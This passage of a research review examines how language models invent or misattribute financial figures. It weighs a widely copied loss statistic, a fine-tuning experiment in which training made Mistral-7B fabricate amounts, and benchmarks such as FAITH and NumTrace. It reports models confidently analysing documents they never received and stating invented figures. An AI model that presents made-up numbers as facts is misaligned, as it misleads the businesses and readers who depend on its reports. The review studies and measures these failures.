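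Later writers repeated the number but did not always give its origin. Four Dots credits AllAboutAI. Parekh, in *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight*, credits Four Dots, and Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* credits "Nova Spivack's research". AlgeriaTech mentions only "industry data". A search for the figure finds many pages that agree, but their writers copied it from one another or from the same source.

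A second statistic quoted alongside it has changed in meaning. Spivack writes that 47% of business users of AI had made a major decision based on "potentially inaccurate" AI content, and credits a Deloitte survey. AlgeriaTech calls the content "hallucinated", which is a much stronger claim. Four Dots applies the 47% to executives who used "unverified" content. At most one of these descriptions can match the survey exactly. The number stayed the same while its description changed, as happens when a figure is misattributed, whether people or language models did the copying.

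A credible estimate would have to start from a sample of companies, establish how often AI errors cost them money and how much, and then scale up the result. This would be difficult at each step, because companies would have to notice the errors, separate them from ordinary mistakes and agree to report them. The uncertainty would probably run to tens of billions of dollars, so the decimal place in "67.4" is suspicious. The total equals more than 230,000 full refunds of Deloitte's Australian fee, although that doesn't disprove it, since most of the cost could be staff time. But without a method, there is no reason to believe the figure even as an order of magnitude.

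The true cost could be lower or higher. The claim also covers every type of hallucination in every business, so even a well-supported version wouldn't show how much damage wrong figures in financial summaries cause.

### Why most errors stay private

Nobody has a reliable count to replace it, partly because companies have little reason to disclose internal errors. A listed company has to correct a material error in its published accounts, but it generally has no similar duty to correct a wrong number on a board slide. Disclosure can bring embarrassment, legal claims and awkward questions for whoever approved the document. Many errors probably go unnoticed, and someone who spots one may fix it without learning that a model produced it. Some managers may not see a problem. The person who corrected the two figures in a meeting also said they raised the matter with the head of the team behind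 the tool, who replied that inaccuracies were acceptable because the tool was so convenient.

By mid-September 2026, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,041 court decisions involving AI-hallucinated material in legal filings, according to EliteContentMarketer's *AI Hallucination Rate 2026*, though some of those cases are only alleged. The total is large because courts bring such errors into the open. Unlike board papers, legal filings are read by opposing lawyers, who have every reason to look up each case cited, and the judge's decision is usually public.

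General counts of AI incidents are much smaller. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents of all kinds in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford University figures quoted by EliteContentMarketer. Such counts seem to miss many errors. In a survey of marketers, more than a third admitted that AI errors had reached the public, according to BriefGlance's *The Hidden Cost of AI* (2026). The marketing agency NP Digital ran the survey, and marketing copy differs from accounting, but few of those errors can have entered any database.

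Incidents also vary in how much error they cover. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* covers the whole KPMG report, with its dozens of faulty citations and disputed case studies, while another entry could cover a single bad sentence. The total might have risen from 233 to 362 because AI made more errors, more people used it or more people were looking for errors. GPTZero's automated search alone would raise the total even if consultants' reports were no worse than before.

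Nobody knows what share of cases becomes public, so the total can't be calculated from the known ones. Twenty known cases would imply 200 in all if one in ten came to light, but 2,000 if one in a hundred did. The share surely differs by type of error. Anyone with a search engine can expose an invented journal article in a public report, but only someone with access to the company's accounts can find the mistake when a board paper gives last year's operating profit as this year's.

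## Summaries of texts that contain no figures: a fine-tuning experiment

Researchers who run an experiment have both the source and the summary, so they can count errors that a company would never disclose. Li and Liu did this to test the common assumption that extra training on financial text and arithmetic makes a model state fewer wrong figures. In their experiment, the extra training led the model to invent far more figures. The evidence that the financial text did harm is strong, but the evidence that the arithmetic did is much weaker than Li and Liu suggest.

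### Three versions of one model

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialized set of examples. Each example pairs a request with a good response, and the training makes similar responses more likely. A company might fine-tune a model to write in the style of its own reports. Fine-tuning can take little computing power. Li and Liu used one graphics card with 12 GB of memory, and each run finished within several hours.

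They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and compared three versions of it:

| Version | Extra training |
|---|---|
| Base | None |
| Language | 1,000 examples of summarizing financial text and listing its key points and risks |
| Combined | Language examples, 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations |

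Each version then summarized the same 240 short passages, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from real 10-Ks. Half of each group contained absolute amounts, such as revenue in dollars. The other half contained none, though some had percentages. Any sum of money in a summary of those passages therefore came from outside the text.

One passage, from the chipmaker Nvidia's 10-K, gives data center revenue growth of 142% in fiscal 2025 but no amounts. The base model kept the 142% and added no figures. The language version replaced it with 13% growth and added revenue of "USD 1.3 billion" and operating cash flow of "USD 1038 million". It also reported a fall in operating income. The combined version also gave revenue as "USD 1.3 billion", with data center revenue growth of 14%. Nvidia's actual revenue that year was about $130 billion.

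### Three levels of detectability

Li and Liu sort unsupported claims by how hard they are to detect:

| Level | What the summary adds | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | An amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | Search for currency signs next to numbers |
| Covert-explicit | An amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | Extract the numbers and look for each in the passage |
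| Covert-implicit | A claim about quantity with no number | "maintained stable net debt" | Interpret the claim and compare it with the passage |

The levels describe how to find a claim rather than what is wrong with it. "USD 3.3 billion" and "3.3 billion" would both be fabricated figures if the passage gave no such amount. A misattributed figure, such as last year's revenue reported as this year's, would usually count as clean.

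The program that detected unsupported claims was reliable only for overt ones, so only the overt rates can be relied on. Two people independently checked its output for 50 of the passages. Among the claims that both considered unsupported, the program had missed 1 of 88 overt ones, 34 of 73 covert-explicit ones and 16 of 35 covert-implicit ones. It also flagged covert-implicit claims in 17.9% of the base model's summaries and only 3.8% of the language version's, but according to Li and Liu, most of those in the base model's summaries were faithful paraphrases, such as "remained stable", that the program had wrongly flagged.

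### How often each version invented an amount

This table gives the share of summaries in which the program found an invented amount with a currency:

| Passages | Number | Base | Language | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts | 80 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10-K, no amounts | 40 | 2.5% | 90% | 70% |
| Synthetic, with amounts | 80 | 0% | 58.8% | 95% |
| 10-K, with amounts | 40 | 35% | 90% | 85% |
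| All | 240 | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for the combined version, but its tables give 90.8%, which matches the count of 218 out of 240 summaries. The 98% may be left over from an earlier round of the experiment, since the paper compares some of its results with "the original findings".

The base model's 5.4% is also an error, because the count beside it is 15 out of 240, or 6.3%. The true rate is probably lower than either figure. Fourteen of the 15 flagged summaries came from 10-K passages that contained amounts, and Li and Liu say the program flagged them even though the model had copied the amounts correctly. That leaves one summary out of 240 that may contain an invented number.

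The passages without amounts allow the cleanest comparison, because no correctly copied amount can be mistaken for an invented one. On those 120 passages, the base model invented an amount once (0.8%), the language version 116 times (96.7%) and the combined version 108 times (90%). The paper gives the rates for the two fine-tuned versions as 90–100%, but that range leaves out the combined version's 70% on 10-K passages. Even 70% is much too far above the base model's rate to be due to chance.

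Fine-tuning improved the model at other tasks. On a five-point automatic scale, the language version's score rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for listing key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for listing risks, while its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6. These averages cover only ten samples per task, but a company that tested only the lists would have concluded that the training had worked.

### Arithmetic skill and restraint

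Li and Liu conclude that arithmetic training made invented amounts more frequent, because the overall rate rose from 82.5% to 90.8%. But the whole increase comes from synthetic passages with amounts. On the 80 passages from 10-Ks, the number of summaries with an invented amount fell from 72 to 62. The rate also fell on passages without amounts, which Li and Liu use to define numerical discipline, so by their definition the combined version was slightly more disciplined than the language version. These declines are small and could be due to chance, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that arithmetic training does harm in general.

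The combined version was also trained on more examples than the language version (3,500 versus 1,000), which might explain the difference. To test this, the researchers trained another version on 3,500 language examples and no calculations. It invented amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, a smaller share than either of the other fine-tuned versions. They took this as proof that the type of examples mattered, not the number.

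This control has a serious flaw. On synthetic passages, the only kind on which arithmetic training seemed to do damage, the extra version tended to repeat one sentence until it reached the length limit. The repeated sentence was mostly accurate, which left little room for inventions and made the 64.6% artificially low. Because both comparisons use that figure, it exaggerates both the drop from 82.5% to 64.6%, as Li and Liu acknowledge, and the rise from 64.6% to 90.8%, which they say is unaffected. The combined version's training also included 500 questions about financial concepts, so even a sound control would not have isolated the effect of the arithmetic.

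The experiment better supports the paper's distinction between competence and discipline. The researchers trained another version on calculations alone and tested it on 50 financial calculations. It came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of them. The base model did so on none, yet it almost never invented an amount in a summary.

It is also plausible that the model learned to calculate but not when to leave a number out, because the calculation exercises never showed it when to do so. The most direct test would have been to have the version trained only on calculations summarize the 240 passages, but the experiment did not include this.

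### Stock figures learned in training

The fine-tuned versions used the same amounts again and again in summaries of unrelated passages:

| Phrase | Base | Language | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "USD 3.3 billion" | 0% | 37% | 2% |
| "USD 1033 million" | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| "USD 1011 million" | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| "USD 138 million" | 0% | 18% | 27% |
| "operating cash flow of USD" | 0% | 97% | 80% |

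Li and Liu call this *template injection*. They suggest that the base model shortened the passage, while the fine-tuned versions wrote a typical financial summary, with revenue, growth and cash flow, and filled any gaps with generic figures. This would explain why the language version gave Nvidia a revenue that would fit a much smaller company.

The repetition of exact amounts is good evidence for this account, since the content of 240 unrelated passages would not explain why "USD 1011 million" appears half the time. The paper also reports that 84% of the language version's 236 summaries with a stock phrase had an invented amount, compared with none of the four summaries without a stock phrase. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because many of the stock phrases are themselves amounts with a currency, so the two measures overlap by design. The most common phrase, "operating cash flow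 of USD", can also introduce a correct figure.

The listed phrases do not explain all the invented amounts, since the combined version also invented amounts in 16 of the 33 summaries that contained none of those phrases. It is unclear whether the model memorized "USD 3.3 billion" from particular examples or assembled it from common pieces. Counting how often the amount occurs in the training examples would help settle this, and the researchers have published the code that generates the synthetic examples.

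A reader who saw only one of these summaries would have no reason to suspect that its operating cash flow was a reused figure, but someone who compared summaries of several companies could notice that they all had the same one.

### A small model and a narrow training set

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 dates from 2023 and is tiny by current standards. Li and Liu argue that companies often choose models of this size for fine-tuning because they are cheap to train and run. That may be true, but the experiment can't show whether a leading model would also start inventing figures after fine-tuning. A larger model might not produce the stock figures, or it might invent amounts better suited to each company, which would be harder to spot.

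The training examples are a bigger concern because they were synthetic and similar in structure. If most of the example summaries included revenue and cash flow, the model would have learned to include them every time. Adding many passages without amounts, paired with summaries that also had none, might have prevented this. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning on an inexpensive, reasonable-looking training set can make a model start inventing figures, but not that financial fine-tuning must do so.

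*Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) is a possible counterexample. It tested whether 24 models would decline to answer questions about 10-Ks when the document was missing or was the wrong one. Palmyra-Fin, a model specialized for finance, did best overall. Its maker, Writer, also designed the test, and the comparison doesn't include the same model before its financial training. But the result suggests that a model can specialize in finance and still decline when it should.

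Developers can also create training examples by removing information. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes a method for reasoning problems in which a program deletes a random sentence that contains a number, then a language model judges whether the problem is still solvable. If it is not, the altered problem becomes an example of missing information. Li and Liu propose something similar for summaries but leave it to future work.

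### Newer models and missing sources

A model may also be asked about a document it never received, for instance because an upload failed. In tests by Kamble and colleagues, models properly refused between 21% and 68% of the time when the 10-K was missing. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 43% of the time and its o3-mini 51%. Most models properly refused more often when they received an irrelevant document, including GPT-4o (52%) and o3-mini (67%).

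Across both conditions, o3-mini declined properly in 63% of cases when the user asked a question, but in only 27% when the user asked for a piece of writing, such as a blog post. That is a bad sign for summaries and board papers, which are also pieces of writing. However, the test also counted answers from general knowledge as failures, so not every failure was a false figure. Another language model did the scoring.

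Later models seem to do better. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked its models about images it had removed from the request, o3 answered confidently 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 9%. The essay is credited to Claude, so it is a weak source for these numbers. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes an April 2026 test in which Anthropic used 500 prompts that referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled placeholders. Claude Mythos Preview responded honestly to 93.8% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 to 91.8%.

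A model that avoids guessing in one situation may not avoid it in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to invent missing inputs. But on factual questions without a source, it abstains less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gives more wrong answers.

The format of the answer can matter as much as the model. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, showed 13 models social media posts with counts of likes and replies but without the replies themselves, then asked how people were reacting. The models answered in prose, in a form with an option for "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required an answer in every field. These are some of the rates at which they invented a reaction:

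| Model | Prose | Form with the option | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |

Opus 4.8 kept its rate low on the required form mainly by refusing to fill it in, which could break software that expects a completed form. Even when Usman told six models not to infer a reaction, four of them still inferred one on the required form, though this part of the test had only ten trials per model.

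Mistral 7B's 82% in prose is far higher than the 0.8% for the base model in the fine-tuning experiment. The two tests may have used different releases of Mistral 7B, but the requests also differed. A summary can be complete without any amounts, while a question about people's reactions is hard to answer without describing one. The base model's low rate may therefore be due in good part to an easy request.

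In a second set of trials, GPT-5.5 received customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. When the form required it to choose the customer's mood from a list, it invented one in all 20 trials, but when the form required a quotation, it never invented one, because it could write "no quote available" instead. Usman did not test amounts of money, but these results suggest that a model might also invent a figure for next year's revenue if the form accepts only a number.

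## Figures drawn from company filings: FAITH and NumTrace

For *FAITH*, Zhang and colleagues created more than 2,700 fill-in-the-blank sentences by hiding numbers in companies' annual reports, one at a time. They then asked models to restore each number from the report's tables. The tables almost always contained the number or the inputs for calculating it, so the test measures how often models make errors when they have the source data. In *NumTrace*, published in October 2026, agents instead search a collection of filings and write their own sentences. A program then checks both the digits of each number and what the number refers to.

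### How FAITH hides a number

The sentences come from 10-Ks filed in 2024 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Zhang and colleagues used the section in which management explains the year's results. If Northfield had written "Revenue grew 20% to $480 million", the hidden number might be the 20% or the $480 million. The model receives the incomplete sentence, the sentences on either side of it, the section's tables (about 19 on average) and the line that introduces each table.

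The researchers hid a number only if it had a single correct answer. They therefore chose numbers with a unit or scale, and told the model what type of value to supply, since "revenue grew by" could precede either a percentage or an amount. The number also had to agree with the tables, which they assumed because companies edit 10-Ks carefully. Finally, they kept a number only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all agreed that it could be worked out from the material supplied.

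That left 2,406 numbers from 453 companies. For all but about 20 of them, at least one of the 16 models tested gave the right number, so few can have been impossible to restore. Finance experts also hand-labeled a set of 300 numbers from nine companies.

A scoring program compares the model's answer with the hidden number. It treats "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" as equal, and it rounds both numbers to the precision of the less precise one. This reasonably allows answers like "$1.2 billion", but it makes the scoring very lenient with round numbers. If the filing said $480 million and the model answered $500 million, the program would treat the answer as precise only to the nearest hundred million, round 480 up to 500 and accept it. But the program is strict about units, and it counts a correct number as an error if the dollar sign is missing.

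### Errors by type of task

This table gives the share of numbers that three leading models of mid-2025 restored wrongly. "Small" is the set that experts labeled.

| Task | Set | Numbers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | Small | 212 | 3.3% | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| | Main | 1,606 | 8.2% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| One item compared across periods or categories | Small | 58 | 8.6% | 6.9% | 12.1% |
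| | Main | 635 | 6.0% | 17.4% | 9.6% |
| Two items combined | Small | 22 | 4.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| | Main | 135 | 3.7% | 5.9% | 22.2% |
| Three or more items, or several steps | Small | 8 | 25.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| | Main | 10 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 70.0% |
| All | Small | 300 | 5.0% | 7.0% | 10.3% |
| | Main | 2,406 | 8.1% | 4.4% | 10.8% |

Zhang and colleagues highlight an error rate of 10–20% for the best models on multi-step calculations. That range is based on ten numbers, of which Gemini got one wrong and Claude two. With the small set included, Gemini got 3 of 18 wrong, Claude got 7 wrong and GPT-4.1 got 12 wrong. Long calculations were clearly hard for GPT-4.1, but 18 numbers are too few to estimate any model's error rate precisely.

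In the main set, Gemini did better on calculations with two items than on simple lookups. Most of its errors there concerned units. It gave the right number 97.8% of the time but the right unit only 93.1% of the time, so some of its "hallucinations" may have been missing symbols.

The 17.4% error rate for Claude is inconsistent with the rest of its column. Claude's four main-set rates together imply an overall error rate of almost 8%, but the published figure is 4.4%, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong. If the 17.4% is correct, Claude's overall error rate was about the same as Gemini's instead of much lower.

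Weaker models often got the scale of a figure wrong, for instance writing "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting these errors alone would have raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 37.0% to 57.7%.

The hardest calculations required a model to understand a transaction. One sentence said that a fund had paid a hidden amount for 90% of a venture, which had bought a shopping center for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude multiplied $62.1 million by 90% and answered $55.9 million. But the venture had paid for much of the shopping center with a mortgage, and a table gave an 18.1% share of that mortgage as $7.2 million. Gemini used this to estimate the whole mortgage at $39.7 million, which left $22.4 million for the owners to pay. It then took 90% of that and got $20.2 million, the figure in the filing. (Without the rounding along the way, the result is $20.1 million.)

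The $55.9 million figure was miscalculated, but FAITH's score doesn't show this because it counts wrong formulas, wrong columns and invented numbers all simply as errors.

### Three verdicts on each figure

NumTrace was designed to separate these cases. Its 540 questions draw on 2,163 documents from the SEC's public database. Only 120 of the questions concern financial statements, such as a company's debt or earnings per share. Another 200 are about deferred compensation, pay that executives have earned but will receive later. The remaining 220 are about Form 13F, a quarterly report in which large investment managers list their holdings.

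The meaning of a number on these forms often depends on a rule that isn't printed beside it. A value of 5,000 on a Form 13F means $5 million if the manager filed the form before January 3, 2023, but $5,000 if they filed it later. Some amendments replace the rows of the original form, while others add to them.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All three followed the same fixed steps. The model wrote up to six search queries, and a keyword search engine returned five passages for each. The model copied the lines it needed from these passages, then chose the units and formulas. A program did the arithmetic, and the model wrote a short report with citations.

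A scoring program then gave three verdicts on each number in the report:

- *Value* is whether the digits match the cited source, or, for a calculated number, whether the inputs match and the arithmetic is right.
- *Binding* is whether the number refers to what the report says it does. It covers the entity (such as a company), concept (such as revenue), period, unit and scope (such as one firm or a whole group).
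- *Support* is whether the cited source is authoritative and up to date, and backs both the number and its description.

One question was how many shares of the video game company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a row of a Form 13F, so it passed the value check. But the row is for one firm in the group, and the group's total across three filers was 2,854,645 shares. The answer failed the binding check on both entity and scope. It also failed the support check, because a row about one firm can't support a claim about the group.

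Comparing the answer with the correct total would have revealed the error, but not whether the model had invented the number, miscalculated it or taken it from the wrong row.

### Right number, wrong account

The researchers call a figure that passes the value check and fails the binding check a "right number, wrong account" error. To calculate the rate, let *V* be 1 if a claim passes the value check and 0 if it fails, and let *B* be the same for binding. For *N* claims,

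rate = (1/*N*) × the sum of *V* × (1 − *B*) over all claims

A claim adds 1 to the sum only if *V* is 1 and *B* is 0. Suppose an agent makes ten claims about Northfield:

| | Claim | *V* | *B* | *V* × (1 − *B*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revenue in 2025 was $480 million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Revenue in 2024 was $400 million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Revenue grew 20% in 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Cost of goods sold in 2025 was $312 million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
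| 5 | Gross profit in 2025 was $168 million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Gross profit in 2024 was $148 million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Operating profit in 2025 was $52 million | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | Operating expenses in 2025 were $108 thousand | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | Gross margin in 2025 was 12.5% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | Operating expenses in 2024 were $69 million | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Claim 7 has the wrong period. Claim 8 has the wrong unit but still passes the value check, which ignores factors of a thousand. The division in claim 9 is correct, but the result is the operating margin, which is the wrong concept. Claim 10 reverses the digits of 96.

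The rate is 3/10, or 30%, which is the difference between the 90% of claims that pass the value check and the 60% that pass both checks. Subtracting the binding pass rate (70%) from the value pass rate (90%) would give only 20%, because claim 10 fails the value check but passes the binding check.

Four of the ten claims fail a check, and three of those four, or 75%, are wrong-account errors. If the agent made a thousand more correct claims, that share would stay at 75%, but the rate of wrong-account errors among all claims would fall from 30% to about 0.3%. An error type can therefore account for most of an agent's failures even when the agent rarely makes it.

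### Wrong concepts, periods and units

Real examples from the test include some that would mislead a reader badly and some that would hardly mislead at all.

DeepSeek made the clearest period error. Asked about Microsoft's debt at the end of fiscal 2026, it gave the portion of long-term debt due within a year as $7,832 million, a figure from a first-quarter report. The correct figure was $9,227 million.

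Claude misread the dollar amounts in a JPMorgan table of deferred pay as thousands of dollars, turning $542 into "$0.54 million".

The concept error is more debatable. One question was how much of ExxonMobil's debt was due within one year, and the correct answer was $4,955 million. Claude and GPT both gave $4,892 million, which leaves out $63 million of bank loans. But GPT's report described its figure as "long-term debt due within one year", which is the label used in the filing. That description is true, although it doesn't fully answer the question. The scoring program marked it as a wrong-account error because the program often takes the concept from the question, not from the agent's wording.

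Concept errors make up 64% of wrong-account errors, and it isn't clear how many of them are true statements of this kind. In another 37 cases, the agent's number equaled the correct answer. For example, one agent gave the right limit on how much pay Apple's executives could defer, but cited the 2024 document instead of the 2022 one. The limit was the same in both years, so only the evidence was wrong.

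### How often the agents failed

The headline result is that wrong-account errors make up between 67.5% and 81.8% of each agent's failing claims. Most claims did not fail, however:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Failed any check | 7.6% | 6.8% | 22.0% |
| Failed the value check | 1.0% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Wrong-account rate, all claims | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
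| Financial statements | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Deferred compensation | 1.0% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Form 13F | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |
| Wrong-account share of failing claims | 81.8% | 77.2% | 67.5% |

Copying errors were very rare. A financial analyst reviewed a sample of 360 claims and found that 26 of the 31 that had failed the value check had correct values. When the analyst's judgments were weighted to represent all scored claims, the value pass rate was 99.7%. The rate was high partly because a program did the arithmetic and the value check ignores mistakes of scale.

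The overall rates depend heavily on one type of question. Sixty questions, like the one about Point72, asked for the combined holding of a group of investment managers. They made up 11% of the test but 44% of the wrong-account errors, and in half of those errors the agent reported one firm's holding as the group's. Claude, for instance, reported that Prudential's group held 23,240,649 Broadcom shares, but that was the holding of one member, Jennison Associates. The correct total was 28,526,203. Without the group questions, the wrong-account rate falls to 2.7% for Claude, 1.7% for GPT and 11.3% for DeepSeek.

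The agents could usually read the form. Claude and GPT passed the binding check every time a question asked about one firm's position, but they failed when they had to work out which firms' rows to add together.

"Wrong account" is also a broader category than misattribution, because it includes miscalculated figures such as Northfield's 12.5% gross margin. Separating them gives this breakdown of the failing claims:

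| | Claude | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct arithmetic, but not the result asked for | 39 | 37 | 103 |
| Other wrong-account errors, mostly misattributed figures | 51 | 34 | 130 |
| Failed on value or only on support | 20 | 21 | 112 |
| All failing claims | 110 | 92 | 345 |

Misattributed figures therefore account for roughly 37–46% of the failures. They make up about 3.5% of all Claude's scored claims, 2.5% of GPT's and 8.3% of DeepSeek's. The researchers report higher shares, 54–72%, because they exclude miscalculated figures from the total as well as from the count of errors. On either measure, misattribution was far more common than copying the wrong digits.

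### How far to trust these rates

The agents often lacked the evidence they needed. In a separate check with standard searches, the search system found every necessary passage for only 57% of the questions, and for 10% of those about a manager's three largest holdings. If the search misses the largest holding, the agent will rank the wrong ones, even if it reads the retrieved passages correctly. DeepSeek made this error with the financial firm Jefferies. It correctly calculated the change in Jefferies' Alphabet shares, but the firm's largest position was an S&P 500 fund. The 13F results therefore partly measure the search system, though an agent should still have said that its evidence was incomplete.

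Claude and GPT each declined to give about 17–18% of the items requested, compared with 3.3% for DeepSeek, which probably explains some of the difference in their error rates. The scoring program also couldn't assess 36.8% of the numbers in Claude's reports, mostly because it had no reference data for the passage cited. Any fabricated figures among them would have gone uncounted.

Another weakness is that the researchers had to decide what counts as a correct answer. Of the 216 rules that determine the reference answers, 22 follow an outside authority, such as the SEC's instructions, and 194 are the researchers' own choices. Most of the questions on long-term debt, for example, include the part due within a year, which other analysts might leave out. An independent programmer followed the written rules and got the same answer for 443 of 444 sampled items. This shows the researchers applied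 their rules consistently, but not that the rules are right.

The researchers examined 224 of Claude's apparent failures and found that errors in the scoring program had caused 172 of them. Fixing the program raised Claude's binding pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8% on the same reports. The researchers had used Claude's reports to find the errors, so the corrected scoring may favor Claude over the other models.

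The analyst's review suggests that the final version is slightly too lenient overall. About 20% of the claims it failed on binding were correct and only about 5% of those it passed were wrong, but far more claims passed than failed. The binding pass rate for all three agents together was 88.0% by the analyst's judgments and 90.6% by the program's. Claude scored higher than GPT by the analyst's judgments but slightly lower by the program's, so the test gives no good reason to rank one above the other.

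The choice of filings matters most for anyone applying the results to business summaries. More than three-quarters of the questions concern Form 13F or deferred compensation, and the researchers favored managers whose filings contained traps. The group questions cover only nine usable groups. Few earnings summaries combine the holdings of related investment firms, so the rates for financial statements are a better guide for those summaries. But many internal reports have to combine figures from subsidiaries or departments, and the group errors may be more relevant to those reports.

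### Agents with search, databases and code

NumTrace's agents couldn't browse the web or run their own code, which might have caused their errors. But studies of better-equipped agents suggest that tools don't eliminate such errors.

*FinRetrieval* (2026) tested agents that could query financial data through tools. Its best configuration, a Claude Opus model with reasoning, made 46 errors. In 29 of them (63%), the agent confused periods, for example by giving a full-year figure for the fourth quarter or misreading how the database labeled fiscal years. In another nine, it chose a similar but wrong series, such as gross production instead of net production.

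In *BigFinanceBench*, Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) gave agents web search, SEC filings and Python. The best agent earned 58.8% of the available points. The score is low partly because the question writers kept only questions that existing systems had failed. Among attempts in which the agent had found every fact and used the right definitions, most models' calculation scores were close together. The stronger models stood out mainly because more of their attempts had the right facts and definitions.

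The results in *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) seem to support the opposite conclusion. All 15 models tested scored 5 to 22 percentage points lower on calculation and forming the answer than on gathering information. The questions stated the company, period and definition where these mattered, which removed much of the opportunity for misattribution. But a wrong input also makes a calculation wrong, so the lower scores don't prove that the models were bad at arithmetic. Claude Opus 5 met 87.6% of the individual criteria, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks without any fault (71.5%).

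Smaller models make more basic mistakes. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested ten open models that run on a single consumer graphics card. Each model had to find a figure in three pages of a filing and quote the text that contained it. In 944 of 10,000 answers, the pages contained the correct figure, but the model gave a wrong one and accurately quoted text containing it. Of these wrong figures, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column, and 13% were for the wrong item.

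In one case, a model looked up the effect of derivatives on Bank of America's results for the first nine months of 2025. It quoted the correct line but answered −2,874, from another column, instead of 3,145. These percentages can't be compared directly with NumTrace's because the 944 exclude any number that appeared nowhere in the quoted text. The percentages cover only the errors that a check for such numbers would miss.

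Nandula also asked the models for figures that were missing from the pages. In 73 of 1,250 attempts, the models gave a number with a matching quotation when they should have abstained. These numbers were real and came from the filing, but they didn't answer the question.

### Change since 2025

The gap between FAITH's 4–8% overall error rates for the two best models of 2025 and NumTrace's 0.7–1.8% wrong-account rates for financial statements doesn't show that errors have fallen, because the tests are too different and no model took both. FAITH specified the number and required an answer, while NumTrace's agents could decline to answer and could choose which additional figures to mention. FAITH also counted a missing dollar sign as an error.

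Comparing full reports raises similar problems. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had four AI research agents, running on 2025 models, write reports on companies' shares. The cited sources supported between 50.2% and 84.9% of the numerical claims, depending on the agent. In NumTrace, between 78.1% and 93.2% of claims passed the support check. But the agents in *Deep FinResearch Bench* cited the open web, where some pages wouldn't load or had changed, whereas NumTrace used a fixed collection of filings.

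The leading models have very probably become better at reading filings, since they have improved so much at other tasks, but the existing results on these tests don't show by how much. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on FAITH, or Claude Sonnet 4 on NumTrace, would give a much better estimate.

The two studies also do not show that misattribution has replaced other errors. Models in 2025 were already writing "$150" for "$150 million", but FAITH did not count misattributed figures separately. NumTrace did, and found that in October 2026, agents that almost never miscopied a digit still reported one firm's shares as a whole group's.

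## Reading and building spreadsheets

NumTrace's agents worked from published filings, but many of the figures in board papers come from a company's own workbooks (Excel files, usually with several sheets, or tabs). Workbooks rarely have anything like XBRL labels. A number's meaning may depend on a heading far above it, the color of its cell or a note on another tab.

Companies use agents to answer questions about existing workbooks and to build new ones. Agents often fail at both tasks, but in the failures researchers have examined closely, they seldom seem to have invented a figure. More often they left something out, misread an instruction or used the wrong method.

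### Questions about lists of investments

*FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on spreadsheets modelled on those used in private equity, where funds buy companies and later sell them. Because real files are confidential, the researchers copied the layouts of eight real spreadsheets and filled them with synthetic data to make 24 files. The largest listed 152 companies in eight funds. The researchers asked each configuration about 500 questions.

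| Type of question | Example | Correct, all ten | Correct, top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | How many funds are there? | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| List extraction | Which companies are in the newest fund? | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Filtering | Which funds have unsold investments? | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| Aggregation | What was the average value of companies at purchase, by fund? | 53.7% | 76.2% |
| Counting | How many unsold investments does each fund have? | 41.7% | 66.7% |
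| Sorting | List all companies by earnings at purchase | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Complex aggregation | What is the median ratio of net debt to earnings? | 19.6% | 33.3% |

The first column of results includes GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model that couldn't fit six of the files into its input. The top three models are a better guide to those of early 2026. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 82.4% of all questions correctly.

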